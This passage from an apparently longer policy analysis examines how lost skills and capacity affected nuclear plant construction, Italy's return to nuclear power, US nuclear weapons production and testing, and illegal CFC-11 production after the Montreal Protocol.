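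Lost skill could have mattered most for productivity at the construction site. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American workers building nuclear plants ordered earlier installed steel and concrete two to three times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. At Vogtle and V.C. Summer, after the long gap in construction, workers installed steel three to four times more slowly than the guidelines assumed and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. Productivity was therefore already poor before the gap and worse after it, especially for concrete. Eash-Gates and colleagues list gaps in skills and training among the possible reasons, along with extra quality checks on the prefabricated modules.

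Forsyth and colleagues report an older finding by the researcher Charles Komanoff that American reactors cost 7 per cent less each time the firm designing the plant doubled the number it had built. At that rate, a firm that had built eight plants and then forgot everything would lose the savings from three doublings, and its costs would rise by about 24 per cent. This probably understates the effect of a long gap in building, because the firms Komanoff studied could still hire experienced suppliers and workers. Vogtle cost 157 per cent more than its first estimate, but American plants begun after 1970 had overrun by an average of 241 per cent, not counting interest, so Vogtle's overrun wasn't unusual even for a country with a busy nuclear industry.

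Lost skill clearly made Vogtle and Flamanville slower and more expensive to build, but it was probably not the main reason for either overrun. The industry also recovered some of its lost skill. *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (2025), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, argues that finishing Vogtle showed the United States can still develop suppliers and train a skilled workforce. Vogtle's cost may still have put off other buyers. As it neared completion, no American utility had signed an order for another reactor. Cheap natural gas gave utilities another reason to wait.

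### Italy's ban

Italy had four nuclear plants. Garigliano had stopped in 1978, Latina and Caorso shut down in the autumn of 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, and Trino shut down in 1987. In a referendum that November, voters repealed rules on choosing sites, on payments to local authorities and on the national electricity company Enel's participation in nuclear projects abroad, according to L'Unione Sarda's *La nuova vita del nucleare dopo quarant’anni di esilio*. The referendum did not ask whether to close the plants, but the government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power and formally closed the last ones in 1990.

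The vote on Enel threatened work on reactors abroad, which was one way to maintain skills, but some Italian companies still did such work. The engineering firm Ansaldo worked on the Cernavodă plant in Romania, and Enel later bought into the Slovak utility that was completing two reactors at Mochovce. These projects preserved the skills of some engineers and managers, but no new nuclear plant has opened in Italy since Caorso in 1981. The remaining nuclear work in Italy was mostly dismantling plants and storing waste, and the country still has no national waste repository.

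Italy has twice passed laws to bring back nuclear power. Silvio Berlusconi's government passed the first in 2009, and officials talked of building French EPRs. Voters repealed it in another referendum in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident. Grandi, an opponent of nuclear power, writes in *Nucleare* (2026) that a 2012 constitutional court ruling limits parliament's freedom to restore a law that voters have repealed, unless political circumstances have changed. He wants a new referendum on the second law.

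Giorgia Meloni's government began work on that law in 2023. The lower house approved it on 4 June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate on 23 September by 81 to 51, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026). Law 169 took effect on 15 October. It gives the government twelve months to write the detailed rules, but does not authorise any plant or designate a site.

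What those rules must cover is a fair guide to what Italy lacks. ADVANT Nctm's *The Return Of Sustainable Nuclear Power* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists a national programme, procedures for choosing sites and licensing plants, rules for fuel and waste, and possible financial support. The government must also reorganise safety supervision and consider creating an independent regulator. Adnkronos' *Nucleare, approvato definitivamente dal Senato il Ddl delega al Governo* reports that the law also provides for training people in new skills.

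In late November Italy's energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, said his ministry would finish its draft decrees in about ten days. On 2 December he told parliament that officials were still completing them and that talks with the prime minister's office and other ministries would begin that month, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Nucleare*. He promised a complete set of rules before the current parliament ends (ANSA's *Nucleare* also reports the session).

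### Whether lost capacity delayed Italy's return

Lost capacity does not explain why Italy took so long to change the law. Parliament voted for a return to nuclear power in 2009, when all four plants had been shut for more than twenty years, and planned to import the reactors. Voters stopped it in a referendum two years later, soon after a nuclear accident. Pichetto Fratin blames politics for much of the silence that followed, saying in Teleborsa's *Nucleare, Pichetto* (2026) that before 2023 there was "almost a tacit ban" on discussing nuclear power. He has an interest in presenting himself as having broken a taboo, but the two referendums support his account.

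Grandi complains that powerful business and financial interests backed the 2009 law, so companies that hoped to build or finance new plants could evidently lobby for them without having run the old ones. His account is evidence against the idea that the industry's collapse prolonged that taboo by removing people who would have argued for new reactors.

Changing the law was also cheap. The 2026 law provides €20 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Adnkronos' *Nucleare, pubblicata la legge delega*. The total of €60 million would cover about 0.5% of the cost of Flamanville. Members of parliament could vote for nuclear power without deciding whether to pay for an industry, so the vote is weak evidence of whether the cost of reversal would deter them.

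Lost capacity matters more for what comes next. In Italpress' *Pichetto “Presto i decreti attuativi sul nucleare, sul gas Italia al sicuro* (2026), Pichetto Fratin says he expects small reactors to start producing electricity around 2035. San Marino RTV's *Nucleare, via libera definitivo del Senato* gives the government's target as 2033 or 2034. Italy therefore has about nine years to write its rules, staff a regulator, choose sites and build, which is about as long as China took just to build each reactor at Taishan. Small reactors could be quicker, because factories abroad would make more of the parts and Italy would need to rebuild less of its own industry. But few countries have built any, so Italy would probably face first-of-a-kind problems too.

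Opponents can already use the wait as an argument. In the Senate debate, opposition parties objected that the law would do nothing to lower energy prices in the near future. A general election is due in 2027, and the next government will inherit the rules before anyone has to order a reactor. If it decides that a return would take too long or cost too much, Italy will be a much better example of the ratchet than it is now. So far, its politicians have changed the law twice even though the country had almost no nuclear industry left.

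## Nuclear weapons after testing and production stopped

Unlike Italy, which chose to give up the industry it is now trying to return to, the United States meant to keep its nuclear weapons industry, but it has still had to relearn parts of it. It stopped making plutonium pits, the cores of its nuclear warheads, in 1989 and has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 23 September 1992, though it has kept a large arsenal throughout.

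Only the halt in testing was a ban. Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium in 1992, and President Clinton extended it. The United States signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, so the moratorium depends mostly on presidential policy. Production of pits stopped because of safety and environmental problems at the plant that made them. Every American government since then has wanted working nuclear weapons, so both halts can help show whether lost skill holds back a state with the will and money to continue.

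### The uninvention argument

Opponents of nuclear disarmament often say that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They argue, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back*, that a state that once had nuclear weapons could always restart production if it felt threatened enough.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, disagreed. They accepted that textbook physics will survive, but argued that designing a weapon also takes tacit knowledge. If so, a state that obtained the documents without the experienced designers should have had to rediscover much of the skill. They found that this had happened repeatedly in the history of weapons programmes.

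By the same argument, if design work stopped and the designers died without training successors, their skill would be lost. A later government would still have the files, but it would be reinventing the weapons more than copying them. In the London Review of Books in 1997, MacKenzie suggested that a halt of "a couple of generations" would make rebuilding significantly harder than most people assume, especially for the compact warheads that missiles carry.

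MacKenzie and Spinardi called this uninvention only in a qualified sense. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they conceded that their research did not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. They also warned that a test ban could destroy some of the knowledge even if states kept their weapons.

### What earlier programmes had to learn again

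The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, expected the design work to be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task was too simple. The laboratory was originally meant to be about the size of a large university's physics department, but it grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

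The Soviet Union tried to copy an American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, had supplied a detailed description in June 1945. Soviet scientists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, yet they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to build the original. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, also set out to copy the bomb, but it took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended up with a different design.

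The best evidence comes from the United States, where espionage and wartime damage played no part. When the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to all the written knowledge at Los Alamos. Their first two tests still failed, according to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Inexperience was probably not the only reason, because the designers were also trying to do things differently from Los Alamos.

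Iraq is a harder case to interpret. Its programme lasted about a decade and employed up to 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and Western companies were willing to sell it equipment. MacKenzie blames its slow progress on the time people needed to learn to use that equipment. But Iraq never produced enough nuclear material for a bomb, so its experience is better evidence about running industrial plant than about designing weapons.

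MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, who insisted that computer simulations did not remove the need for human judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi put the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen, and falling fast. Dennis says there were only 50 at the height of the Cold War, and that the laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable designer. The designers' jobs looked uncertain after the Cold War, which gave them a reason to stress how hard they would be to replace, but the failures at Livermore suggest that they were largely right.

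This history is less encouraging for disarmament than the word "uninvention" implies. The Soviet programme started with no experienced designers in a country devastated by war, and it still succeeded in four years. That is about as long as the German nuclear industry says it would need to restart a closed reactor. A former nuclear power would have its own archives, and probably a stronger economy than the Soviet Union had then. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer.

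Some tacit knowledge is also eventually written down or built into machines. Dennis points out that early users of PCR, a method of copying DNA, depended on an unusually dexterous technician, whereas laboratories now buy a machine that does the job. MacKenzie accepts that much of the original skill in weapons work has been replaced in the same way. Related skills can also survive in ordinary life. Many physicists of the 1930s had learned electronics by building amateur radios, and the Manhattan Project benefited from that experience.

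### The reply from Los Alamos

Benjamin Sims, a researcher at Los Alamos, answered the uninvention argument in 2007. He thought MacKenzie and Spinardi had concentrated too much on the designers. Knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread over many specialties, and it had changed since testing ended but had not vanished. Scientists had once learned from explosions, but now they examined old warheads, ran simulations and worked out how materials age.

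Sims nevertheless accepted that the United States would uninvent its nuclear weapons within a generation or two if it shut down its laboratories and plants completely. He disagrees with MacKenzie and Spinardi about whether a halt to testing alone could do the same. More than thirty years after the last US test, the evidence favours Sims, since the laboratories still certify the arsenal every year and are working on new warheads.

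Spreading knowledge over many specialties makes it harder to lose all of it but easier to lose an essential part. A laboratory might be able to replace a retired designer, but it can't produce a warhead if nobody remembers how to make one of its materials.

### An arsenal that nearly fell apart

A nuclear arsenal takes a lot of effort to maintain, as the United States found in the 1990s. Ritchie describes how the American weapons complex gradually deteriorated after the Cold War, without anyone planning it. Senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, and ambitious officers had less reason to choose a nuclear career. Experienced staff left the laboratories, and money moved from production to cleaning up contaminated sites. The Oak Ridge plant stopped processing uranium for warheads in 1994 because of safety violations and did not restart until the late 1990s.

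Critics in Congress called this "erosion by design" and feared it would lead to unilateral disarmament. Congress set up a commission on keeping weapons expertise, and further reviews in 1997 and 1999 criticised the Energy Department's management and its difficulty in filling senior posts. The government then spent heavily to reverse the decline.

Ritchie takes this as a sign that a weapons complex would decay, perhaps quickly, once a state had agreed to disarm. He is probably right about the decay, but the American government noticed it and paid to stop it, which is the opposite of what a ratchet would produce. His argument holds only if the will to rebuild fades along with the skill. He expects it to fade because disarmament would itself remove much of the weapons' value and legitimacy.

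South Africa is the only state to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. It has shown no sign of wanting them back, so it fails the demand test, and its case cannot show whether losing its weapons designers has helped keep it disarmed.

### Fogbank

The best-known case of lost knowledge in the weapons complex involves a classified material code-named Fogbank. The Oak Ridge plant made it for the W76, a warhead carried by the Navy's submarine missiles, and stopped at the end of the 1980s. In 2000 the government decided to refurbish the W76 instead of replacing it, which required more Fogbank.

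The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the warheads, found that it had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in March 2009 that the NNSA had foreseen the problem but managed it badly. The NNSA had planned to build a new production facility and to practise making the material on a small scale first, but the facility ran late and the agency cut back the practice. According to the GAO, this added $69 million in costs and delayed the work by at least a year.

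Better records might not have been enough. According to an account that Los Alamos published in 2009, the original workers had not known why their own process succeeded. Their successors followed it with modern, cleaner methods and got a material that didn't work properly, because one of the changes had removed something important. The process had depended on how the old plant happened to operate, which no one had ever understood or recorded.

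The Fogbank case supports Sims about where knowledge is found, since the missing people were production workers and engineers rather than the famous few dozen designers. It also supports MacKenzie and Spinardi, because the NNSA had to rediscover what its predecessors had done. But the NNSA succeeded, delivering the first refurbished warhead in 2008 and finishing the programme ten years later. Even adjusted for inflation, the extra $69 million is less than two days' spending on the arsenal at today's rate.

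### Plutonium pits after Rocky Flats

Pit production was a much larger loss. The Rocky Flats plant near Denver could make more than a thousand pits a year. Federal agents raided the plant in June 1989 to look for evidence of environmental crimes, and production stopped later that year and never resumed. Contractors finished demolishing the plant in 2005.

The closure almost ended a weapons programme by itself. As Ritchie notes, it left the United States little choice but to stop making the W88, the Navy's newest warhead, and officials estimated that relocating the plant's work would take at least 12 years. President George H. W. Bush cancelled further production in January 1992. The Soviet Union had dissolved the month before, however, so he also had a good political reason to cancel the warhead.

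Los Alamos learned to make pits again on a small scale. It delivered about 30 for the W88 warhead between 2007 and 2011, never more than 11 in a year. In 2013 the laboratory's director stopped most work in its plutonium building because of safety concerns, and work took several years to resume fully. The laboratory completed the first pit for a new warhead, the W87-1, in October 2024, about 35 years after Rocky Flats stopped making pits.

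Lost capacity cannot explain most of those 35 years, because the government needed few new pits. It was shrinking the arsenal and had thousands of pits from dismantled warheads in storage. In the mid-2000s Congress refused to pay for a large new factory. In 2006 a review by independent scientists found that most types of pit should last at least a century, which further weakened the case for a factory.

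Demand for pits returned in the following decade, when Congress required the NNSA to make at least 80 a year by 2030. The NNSA plans to make 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, in a fuel factory that an earlier programme left unfinished. By 2021 officials had admitted they would miss the deadline. In January 2023 the GAO found that the NNSA had no complete cost estimate or schedule, and it identified at least $18–24 billion in likely costs.

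| Date of estimate | Cost of the Savannah River plant |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.9–11.1 billion |
| 2025 budget request | $18–25 billion |

The 2021 estimate was that the plant would be finished between 2032 and 2035. The project has had legal problems as well as construction problems. In September 2024 a federal judge ruled that the NNSA had broken environmental law by failing to consider alternatives to its two-site plan. A settlement reached in January 2025 requires the agency to carry out a new nationwide environmental study.

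Restoring pit production will therefore take well over a decade from the time Congress demanded it, and will cost several times as much as restarting a reactor like Palisades. Few lost industries have been as expensive to revive. Yet both parties in Congress have so far kept funding the project, despite cost increases that would have ruined a private company. The loss of Rocky Flats has delayed new warheads, but there is no sign that any government has decided to do without them as a result.

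### Keeping the skills without the tests

Testing is different because the government looked for a way to do without it. In the 1990s the Energy Department set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to find and repair faults in ageing warheads and certify that the weapons still worked, all without nuclear explosions. The programme was partly a political bargain. To persuade the Senate to ratify the test ban treaty, Clinton promised in 1997 to maintain the programme, modern laboratories and a basic ability to resume testing. He also promised that a president would be ready to leave the treaty if a serious fault in an essential warhead required a test.

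Critics at the time considered this a risky way to replace what scientists had learned from explosions. Dennis gives some support to that worry, reporting that between 10 and 30 per cent of American tests were done to check the laboratories' computer programs rather than a particular weapon. Ending the tests therefore removed a check on the programs that were to replace them.

Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied both laboratories, divides weapons scientists' training into three periods and calls the last, which had no tests, "virtual". The Energy Department also ran a Knowledge Preservation Project to record what older designers knew before they retired. MacKenzie expected such efforts to succeed only in part, because manufacturing changes over time in ways that are hard to document, and the Fogbank case later confirmed this.

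The United States spends about $25 billion a year on maintaining its arsenal through stewardship and employs 65,500 people at eight main sites, according to New York Times figures relayed in Reporter.gr's *Η επιστροφή της πυρηνικής ρητορικής*. The staff of Los Alamos has grown by half since 2018, to nearly 18,000. Like Japan's research whaling, the programme keeps specialists at work during a ban, but on a much larger scale. Ritchie cites a study in which Sims and Christopher Henke call this work repair, because the laboratories have to rebuild their equipment, institutions and reasons for existing to keep the warheads as they are.

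### How soon the United States could test

Stewardship maintains the skill of judging warheads much better than the skill of testing them by explosion. The government has tried to preserve testing skills separately. Staff at the Nevada test site hold exercises, the laboratories keep people there, and in the 1990s the site had a list of retired testers it could call back. Ritchie records that the official restart time for testing has nevertheless changed several times.

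| Year | Who set it | Time from decision to test |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Clinton | 24–36 months |
| 2001 | George W. Bush, as a goal for 2005 | 18 months |
| 2017 | Energy Department | 6–10 months for a simple test, 24–36 for a fully instrumented one, 60 for one to develop a new capability |

The shortest official estimate of the time needed to resume testing fell from two years to six months while the equipment was wearing out and the testers were retiring. The six-month estimate, made in 2017, assumes waivers, simplified procedures and a test that would reveal little about the weapon. It shows how much sooner a government could test if it lowered its standards, and isn't evidence that skills had improved.

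Outside experts are much more pessimistic. A 2021 study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the United States would struggle to meet the official times, because the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment was no longer in use. It quoted John C. Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, who believed that there was "essentially no test readiness" and that the country would have to reinvent the whole process. Geoffrey Steeves, an Air Force officer, counted 15 specialties needed for an underground test and argued that the country lacked the expertise to bring them together.

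Age alone explains much of this. Someone who worked on the 1992 test at 25 would be about 59 now, and nearly everyone who ran it has retired or died. But some relevant skills remain. On 30 September 2026, the NNSA set off a large chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect other countries' nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Crews had dug a large cavity about 300 metres down and lowered the explosives into it. Such work probably helps preserve some of the digging and measuring skills, though it gives nobody practice with a nuclear device.

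### Trump's instruction to resume testing

President Trump's first administration discussed conducting a nuclear test in 2020 but did not carry one out. On 29 October 2025 he announced that he had ordered the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with rival powers. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question.

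The administration then argued that rivals were already testing. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. The organisation that monitors the test ban said it had detected no explosion that day, and American intelligence agencies disagree with one another, according to Sama News' *ترامب يدرس استئناف التجارب النووية الأمريكية*, which relays a New York Times report. DiNanno also told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that not testing put the United States at an "intolerable" disadvantage, but that the government had not decided what form any tests would take, according to Mediafax's *SUA evaluează reluarea testelor nucleare. Ce spune oficialul Departamentului de Stat*.

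Energy Secretary Chris Wright was less enthusiastic. He told senators in May 2026 that there was no technical need for an explosive test, because the heads of the laboratories had again certified the arsenal, though the president might want one for other reasons. The NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, said his agency carries out more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year. He opposes a return to explosive testing and is prepared to advise the White House against it, according to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, by the Russian state news agency TASS.

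More than a year after the instruction, the United States had not carried out a nuclear explosion. In the autumn of 2026, the government had still not said whether it would, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Trump met the Chinese and Russian presidents in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

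### What has held testing back

Low readiness is a possible but weak explanation for the delay. If the Energy Department's estimate was right, a determined president could have had a simple test within ten months of ordering it. If Hopkins was right, it would have taken longer, but the government would have had to start preparing early, with visible work in Nevada and requests to Congress for money. Officials instead described to the Senate a government that had not yet decided what it wanted.

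Low readiness least hinders a test meant as a political signal, because such a test needs few instruments and could use a warhead that the laboratories already trust. Readiness matters more for a test meant to produce scientific data, and the laboratories say they don't need such a test.

The moratorium also held when the United States was much better prepared to test. Clinton extended it in 1993, although the test teams had been at work the year before. George W. Bush's administration wanted to be able to resume testing sooner, but it did not test either. Lost capacity cannot explain restraint in those years, and the reasons for that restraint still apply.

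One of those reasons is that the United States has more to lose from a general return to testing than its rivals do. It has carried out 1,030 of the world's 2,056 nuclear tests, so it has the most data. Experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) said that other countries would follow if it resumed testing, which would give them a chance to catch up. Russia has said it would respond in kind. This argument against testing does not depend on the condition of the Nevada site.

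The other reason is stockpile stewardship, which has removed most of the technical need for tests. If the laboratories had lost confidence in a major warhead, a president would probably have ordered a test and paid whatever it cost to rebuild the test site, as Congress is paying to restore the production of plutonium pits. The site's poor condition might then have mattered a great deal, because it would have left the country with a doubtful weapon for several years.

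Stewardship may also have changed who argues for testing. The laboratories' work and prestige once depended on tests. Now tens of thousands of jobs and most of their budget depend on the claim that the arsenal is reliable without testing. The laboratories therefore have some interest in certifying the arsenal each year, although one that hid a serious fault would be taking an enormous risk. In Ritchie's terms, the government built a new coalition around a replacement for testing, which gave the laboratories, the group most able to demand tests, a reason not to demand them.

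## CFC production after the Montreal Protocol

In the earlier cases, capacity disappeared mostly because orders stopped or because a closed site cost money to keep. Governments went further with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of gases that damage the ozone layer. They paid factory owners in developing countries to dismantle working plants and had inspectors check that they did. Yet a few years after the final deadline, somebody was making one of these gases again, probably tens of thousands of tonnes a year.

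### A phase-out in stages

American companies began making CFCs in the 1930s. Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to blow the bubbles in foam, but also in aerosol cans, asthma inhalers and the large chillers that cool office buildings. In 1986 the world made 1.07 million tonnes of CFCs, including 908,000 tonnes in 24 industrialised countries. These figures come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Decision XXX/3 TEAP Task Force Report on Unexpected Emissions of Trichlorofluoromethane (CFC-11)* (2019), written by the technical advisers to the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

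The treaty and its later amendments ended CFC production in stages. Developed countries had to freeze it in 1989, cut it by 75 per cent by 1994 and stop in 1996. Developing countries had to freeze theirs in 1999 and stop in 2010. The treaty allowed small exceptions for uses such as inhalers, and one European plant stayed open until 2009 to supply these uses. In developing countries, output of CFC-11 peaked at 46,000 tonnes in 1997, halved by 2003 and fell to 360 tonnes in 2010.

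### Paying owners to dismantle their plants

The treaty's Multilateral Fund, which richer members finance, agreed to pay for ending CFC production in Argentina, China, India, Mexico, North Korea, Romania and Venezuela. The agreements typically set a schedule of cuts and a yearly payment, which the Fund could reduce or withhold if a country missed a target or failed to dismantle a plant. A country could not ask for more money later for the same closures.

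India's agreement compensated producers for the business they would lose and was worth $82 million over ten years, according to Down To Earth's *CFC phase out* (2000). The World Bank's project record *CN ODS IV PHASE OUT PRJ* lists $350 million for China. That project covered several ozone-depleting substances, so CFC producers received only part of the money.

The World Bank and two United Nations agencies supervised the closures, and independent experts verified how much each country produced. When a production line closed, the agencies had to confirm that the owner had dismantled the reactor, distillation towers, product tanks and control equipment and made them unusable for production. On 1 July 2007 China shut five of its last six plants for CFCs and halons, a related group of gases. This was two and a half years ahead of the deadline, according to UNEP's *China Closes Ozone Depleting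 Chemical Plants* (2007).

The Fund paid owners to close their plants, whereas the Admiralty had paid to preserve armour plant. The compensation also gave owners less reason to campaign against the ban. The World Bank (2014) says China's closures contributed directly to worldwide compliance. It ran the project and had an interest in saying so, but reported production did fall almost to zero.

### The gas that stopped declining as expected

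A large stock of CFC-11, known as the bank, remains in old foam and leaks out over decades. Without new production the bank shrinks, and scientists had expected the concentration of CFC-11 in the air to fall faster and faster. Instead it fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and then at about half that rate.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported the slowdown from measurements at remote sites. CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, and slower breakdown there would look like new emissions. But the gap in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by half, and their simulations reproduced a growing gap only when emissions rose. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia.

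A simple model of the atmosphere gave CFC-11 emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–16, which was 13,000 tonnes more than the 2002–12 average, give or take 5,000. More detailed simulations suggested that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the increase. Old foam was an unlikely source of the rest, because the CFC-11 stored in it would have had to leak about twice as fast as fifteen years earlier. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

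*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used data from stations in South Korea and Japan, which pick up polluted air from eastern China, to find where the emissions were coming from. It estimated that CFC-11 emissions from eastern mainland China were 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, give or take 3,000. Most of the increase came from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

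Eastern China was clearly a major source, accounting for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions. The origin of the remainder is unknown, because many populated regions have no station close enough to measure their emissions. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), a later review by the treaty's scientific advisers, put eastern China's share at 60 per cent, plus or minus 40 points.

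### Foam makers and a scarce substitute

The New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, investigated on the ground in 2018. Both suggested that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11 despite the ban, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel also considered rigid insulating foam the likely use, after ruling out others. For example, aerosol makers have much cheaper propellants, and few chillers still run on CFC-11.

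Foam makers had a plausible motive to return to CFC-11. Many had replaced it with HCFC-141b, which also damages the ozone layer and which the treaty is phasing out. Cuts to HCFCs in developing countries began in 2013, the year the unexpected emissions appeared, and made HCFC-141b scarcer and more expensive. Foam makers could go back to CFC-11 with only slight changes to their ingredients, and the panel saw an offer to sell it for $2,200 a tonne. The timing is consistent with the shortage having caused the return, but nobody has proved that it did.

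CFC-11 therefore passes the demand test, but in an unusual way, because the people who wanted the gas back broke the law and no government asked to lift the ban. The case is better evidence about whether lost capacity can prevent cheating than about whether it can stop a government from changing its mind.

The panel estimated that the emissions would have required 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of new CFC-11 a year. Production has to be much larger than emissions because, for each tonne that escapes while foam is being made, three or more stay inside it. If the estimate is right, illegal producers were making about as much CFC-11 as all developing countries had reported at their peak in 1997, or more. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how fast old foam leaks, but even half that amount would be a substantial industry.

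### Feedstocks and equipment that stayed in use

CFC-11 is fairly simple to make from two bulk chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride. Factories that make certain common solvents unavoidably produce some carbon tetrachloride, so closing CFC plants did not end its supply. The panel estimated that up to 305,000 tonnes of it could have been available in 2016 after producers had met their local commitments. The illegal CFC-11 production would have needed between 45,000 and 120,000 tonnes. Only China had enough spare capacity to supply the top of that range.

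Much of the equipment also had legal uses. Plants that make the refrigerants HCFC-22 and HFC-32 can be adapted to produce CFC-11, and their operators presumably have most of the necessary skills. The World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018) notes that the treaty does not limit the production of HCFC-22 as a raw material for other chemicals. Some of those plants can therefore stay open even after HCFC-22 has been phased out as a refrigerant.

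Small producers could make low-grade CFC-11 that was good enough for foam in very small plants with minimal equipment, so they did not need a converted refrigerant plant. They also did not have to rediscover a forgotten process, as Oak Ridge did with Fogbank. The Fund had paid to destroy the specialised capacity, but the shared-use fraction s in the cost model was close to 1.

### What brought emissions down

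In September 2018, four months after Montzka and colleagues published their findings, a Chinese vice-minister of ecology and environment announced inspections to stop the illegal production and use of CFC-11 (Hou 2019, *China phases out 280,000 metric tons of ozone-depleting substances*). By July 2019 China had reported investigating 1,172 companies, destroying two illegal plants and seizing 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11 (Battesti 2019). The Environmental Investigation Agency complained that the plants' capacity, methods and customers were still unclear.

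Global emissions then fell by about a quarter, from 70,000 tonnes in 2018 to about 52,000 in 2019, close to the level before the increase. Chipperfield and colleagues attribute about 60 per cent of the decline since 2014–17 to eastern China, again with a wide margin of error. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021), which used the same Korean and Japanese stations as Rigby and colleagues, put eastern China's emissions at 5,000 tonnes in 2019, compared with about 7,200 before the increase.

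A shortage of capacity is a poor explanation for such a sudden fall, and detection and policing fit the timing much better. Solvent factories still produced carbon tetrachloride, and the panel expected spare capacity for HFC-32 to remain available. Foam makers might have found another cheap blowing agent, but the treaty still restricted HCFC-141b, so at least one reason to cheat remained.

The scientists' published findings may not explain all of the decline in CFC-11 emissions. Making CFC-11 can also release CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride, and Chipperfield and colleagues report that eastern China's emissions of CFC-12 dropped suddenly around 2016 and its emissions of carbon tetrachloride around 2017. Some producers may therefore have stopped, or changed their methods, before the scientists published anything. But global CFC-11 emissions were still high in 2018, so much of the decline probably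 came after the discovery.

Even at the low end of the panel's estimate, producers were making about 110 tonnes a day, so the 29.9 tonnes seized was less than a third of a day's output. Unless the authorities closed far more plants than they had announced by then, most producers must have stopped because they or their customers feared getting caught.

Policing also came late. The emissions rose in 2013, but scientists did not publicly report the rise until 2018. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that unreported production added between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes of emissions by 2019. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how much old foam would have released anyway. They expect the extra gas to delay the global recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years. The damage would have been much greater if the emissions had continued. Fortunately, the banned product escapes into the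 air, where scientists can measure it without entering a factory.

### Whether closing the large plants still helped

The Fund's payments to close the large plants may have made the later policing possible, because they left only small producers to find. Once the declared plants had gone, nobody could pass off illegal CFC-11 as legal output, and a rise in emissions that could not have come from old foam was a strong sign of cheating. Crude plants also leak more than well-operated ones. The panel thought they might lose up to 10 per cent of what they made, compared with an average of about 0.5 per cent.

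The claim that only small producers were left is weak. The panel doubted that very small plants alone could have made 50,000 tonnes or more a year. It thought larger plants built for other chemicals might have taken part, but considered large-scale production at HCFC-22 plants unlikely because inspectors monitor them. China reported destroying two plants, but this doesn't establish whether all the producers were small. Small plants are also harder to find than large ones, even if each does less harm.

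Closing the large plants probably helped, mostly by ending legal production and giving the owners a reason to cooperate, but it did not make CFC-11 hard to produce. Later policy has paid more attention to the related industry. In 2013 the Fund offered China up to $385 million to close HCFC production lines, on condition that any plant receiving money did not switch to making HCFCs for use as raw material, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*. That condition doesn't bind plants that take no money. After the CFC-11 discovery, the treaty's members also reminded one another to license trade in raw materials and asked for a study of how carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride production related to the unexpected emissions, according to a decision published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

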